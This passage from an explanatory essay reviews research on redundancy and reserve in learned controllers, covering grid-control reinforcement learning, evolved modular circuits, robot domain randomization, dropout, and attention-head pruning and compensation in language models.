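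*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) used milder tests, with at most two or four random line cuts a day. Controllers that had also learned to limit switching and stay close to the normal layout kept the grid running longer than those trained on line loads alone. But the tests measured how long the grid lasted, so they don't show whether the better controllers kept more line capacity free or just used it better.

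### Earlier work on varied training

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated logic circuits toward a goal that changed every 20 generations. When the goals shared subtasks, the circuits developed separate modules for them and could adapt quickly after each change. Circuits evolved toward a constant goal usually did not become modular. The changing goals led to faster adaptation rather than a larger reserve, and faster adaptation can make a reserve less necessary. In 2013, Jeff Clune and colleagues found that penalizing networks for their connections could produce modules even if the goal never changed. Modules are therefore weak evidence that a system developed in changing conditions.

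Robotics researchers began varying their simulations in a similar way, and the practice became popular around 2017 as "domain randomization". Each training episode might have different lighting, friction or object weights, to prepare the robot for differences between the simulation and the real world. A robot that can't tell how slippery an object is may need a firmer grip than most objects require. A robot with memory can learn about the object while handling it and adjust its grip. OpenAI's robot hand, which solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019, had this kind of memory. These experiments mainly measured success at the task, so they provide little evidence of how much margin the robots kept.

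Vemula and Gajula used domain randomization, varying the size and condition of the batteries in training. They did not train controllers without this variation, so we can't tell how much it helped, but varying the equipment can't replace training on a storm like Uri.

### Redundancy inside a neural network

An AI system can have backup parts in its own network and still keep no reserve of the resources it manages. The backup parts help its calculations survive damage, but the system will keep a household's battery charged only if those calculations favor doing so.

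Dropout, a training method from the early 2010s, randomly switches off parts of a neural network so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one part. It resembles the random reversals in the power-plant experiment, except that the parts switched off are inside the controller.

Language models contain many attention heads, which work in parallel to pick out relevant earlier text. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments from around 2019 and reports that researchers could remove 70–90% of the heads in a model called BERT with little loss of performance.

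Some attention heads that look redundant have functions that the usual tests don't measure. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed seemingly redundant heads from three models. The models' general language performance stayed the same or improved, but they reproduced 44–94% less memorized text. Many yeast genes that look dispensable in the laboratory also have functions that the usual tests don't cover.

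Language models can also partly compensate for damage. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on the model Pythia-410M that removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text. As more were removed, the combined contribution of backup heads grew, and heads that normally suppress copying became weaker. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in models trained without dropout, so a network can develop it even if training never switches its parts off.

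*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether such compensation is really repair. It argues that some heads oppose others even in an undamaged model. If researchers remove a head, the heads that opposed it have less to counteract, so the output changes less than expected. In one well-studied circuit, all seven of the heads that fit this account were already opposing others before the removal. A head that seems to step in as a backup may therefore only be opposing less, and a network may have less backup than its resistance to damage suggests.
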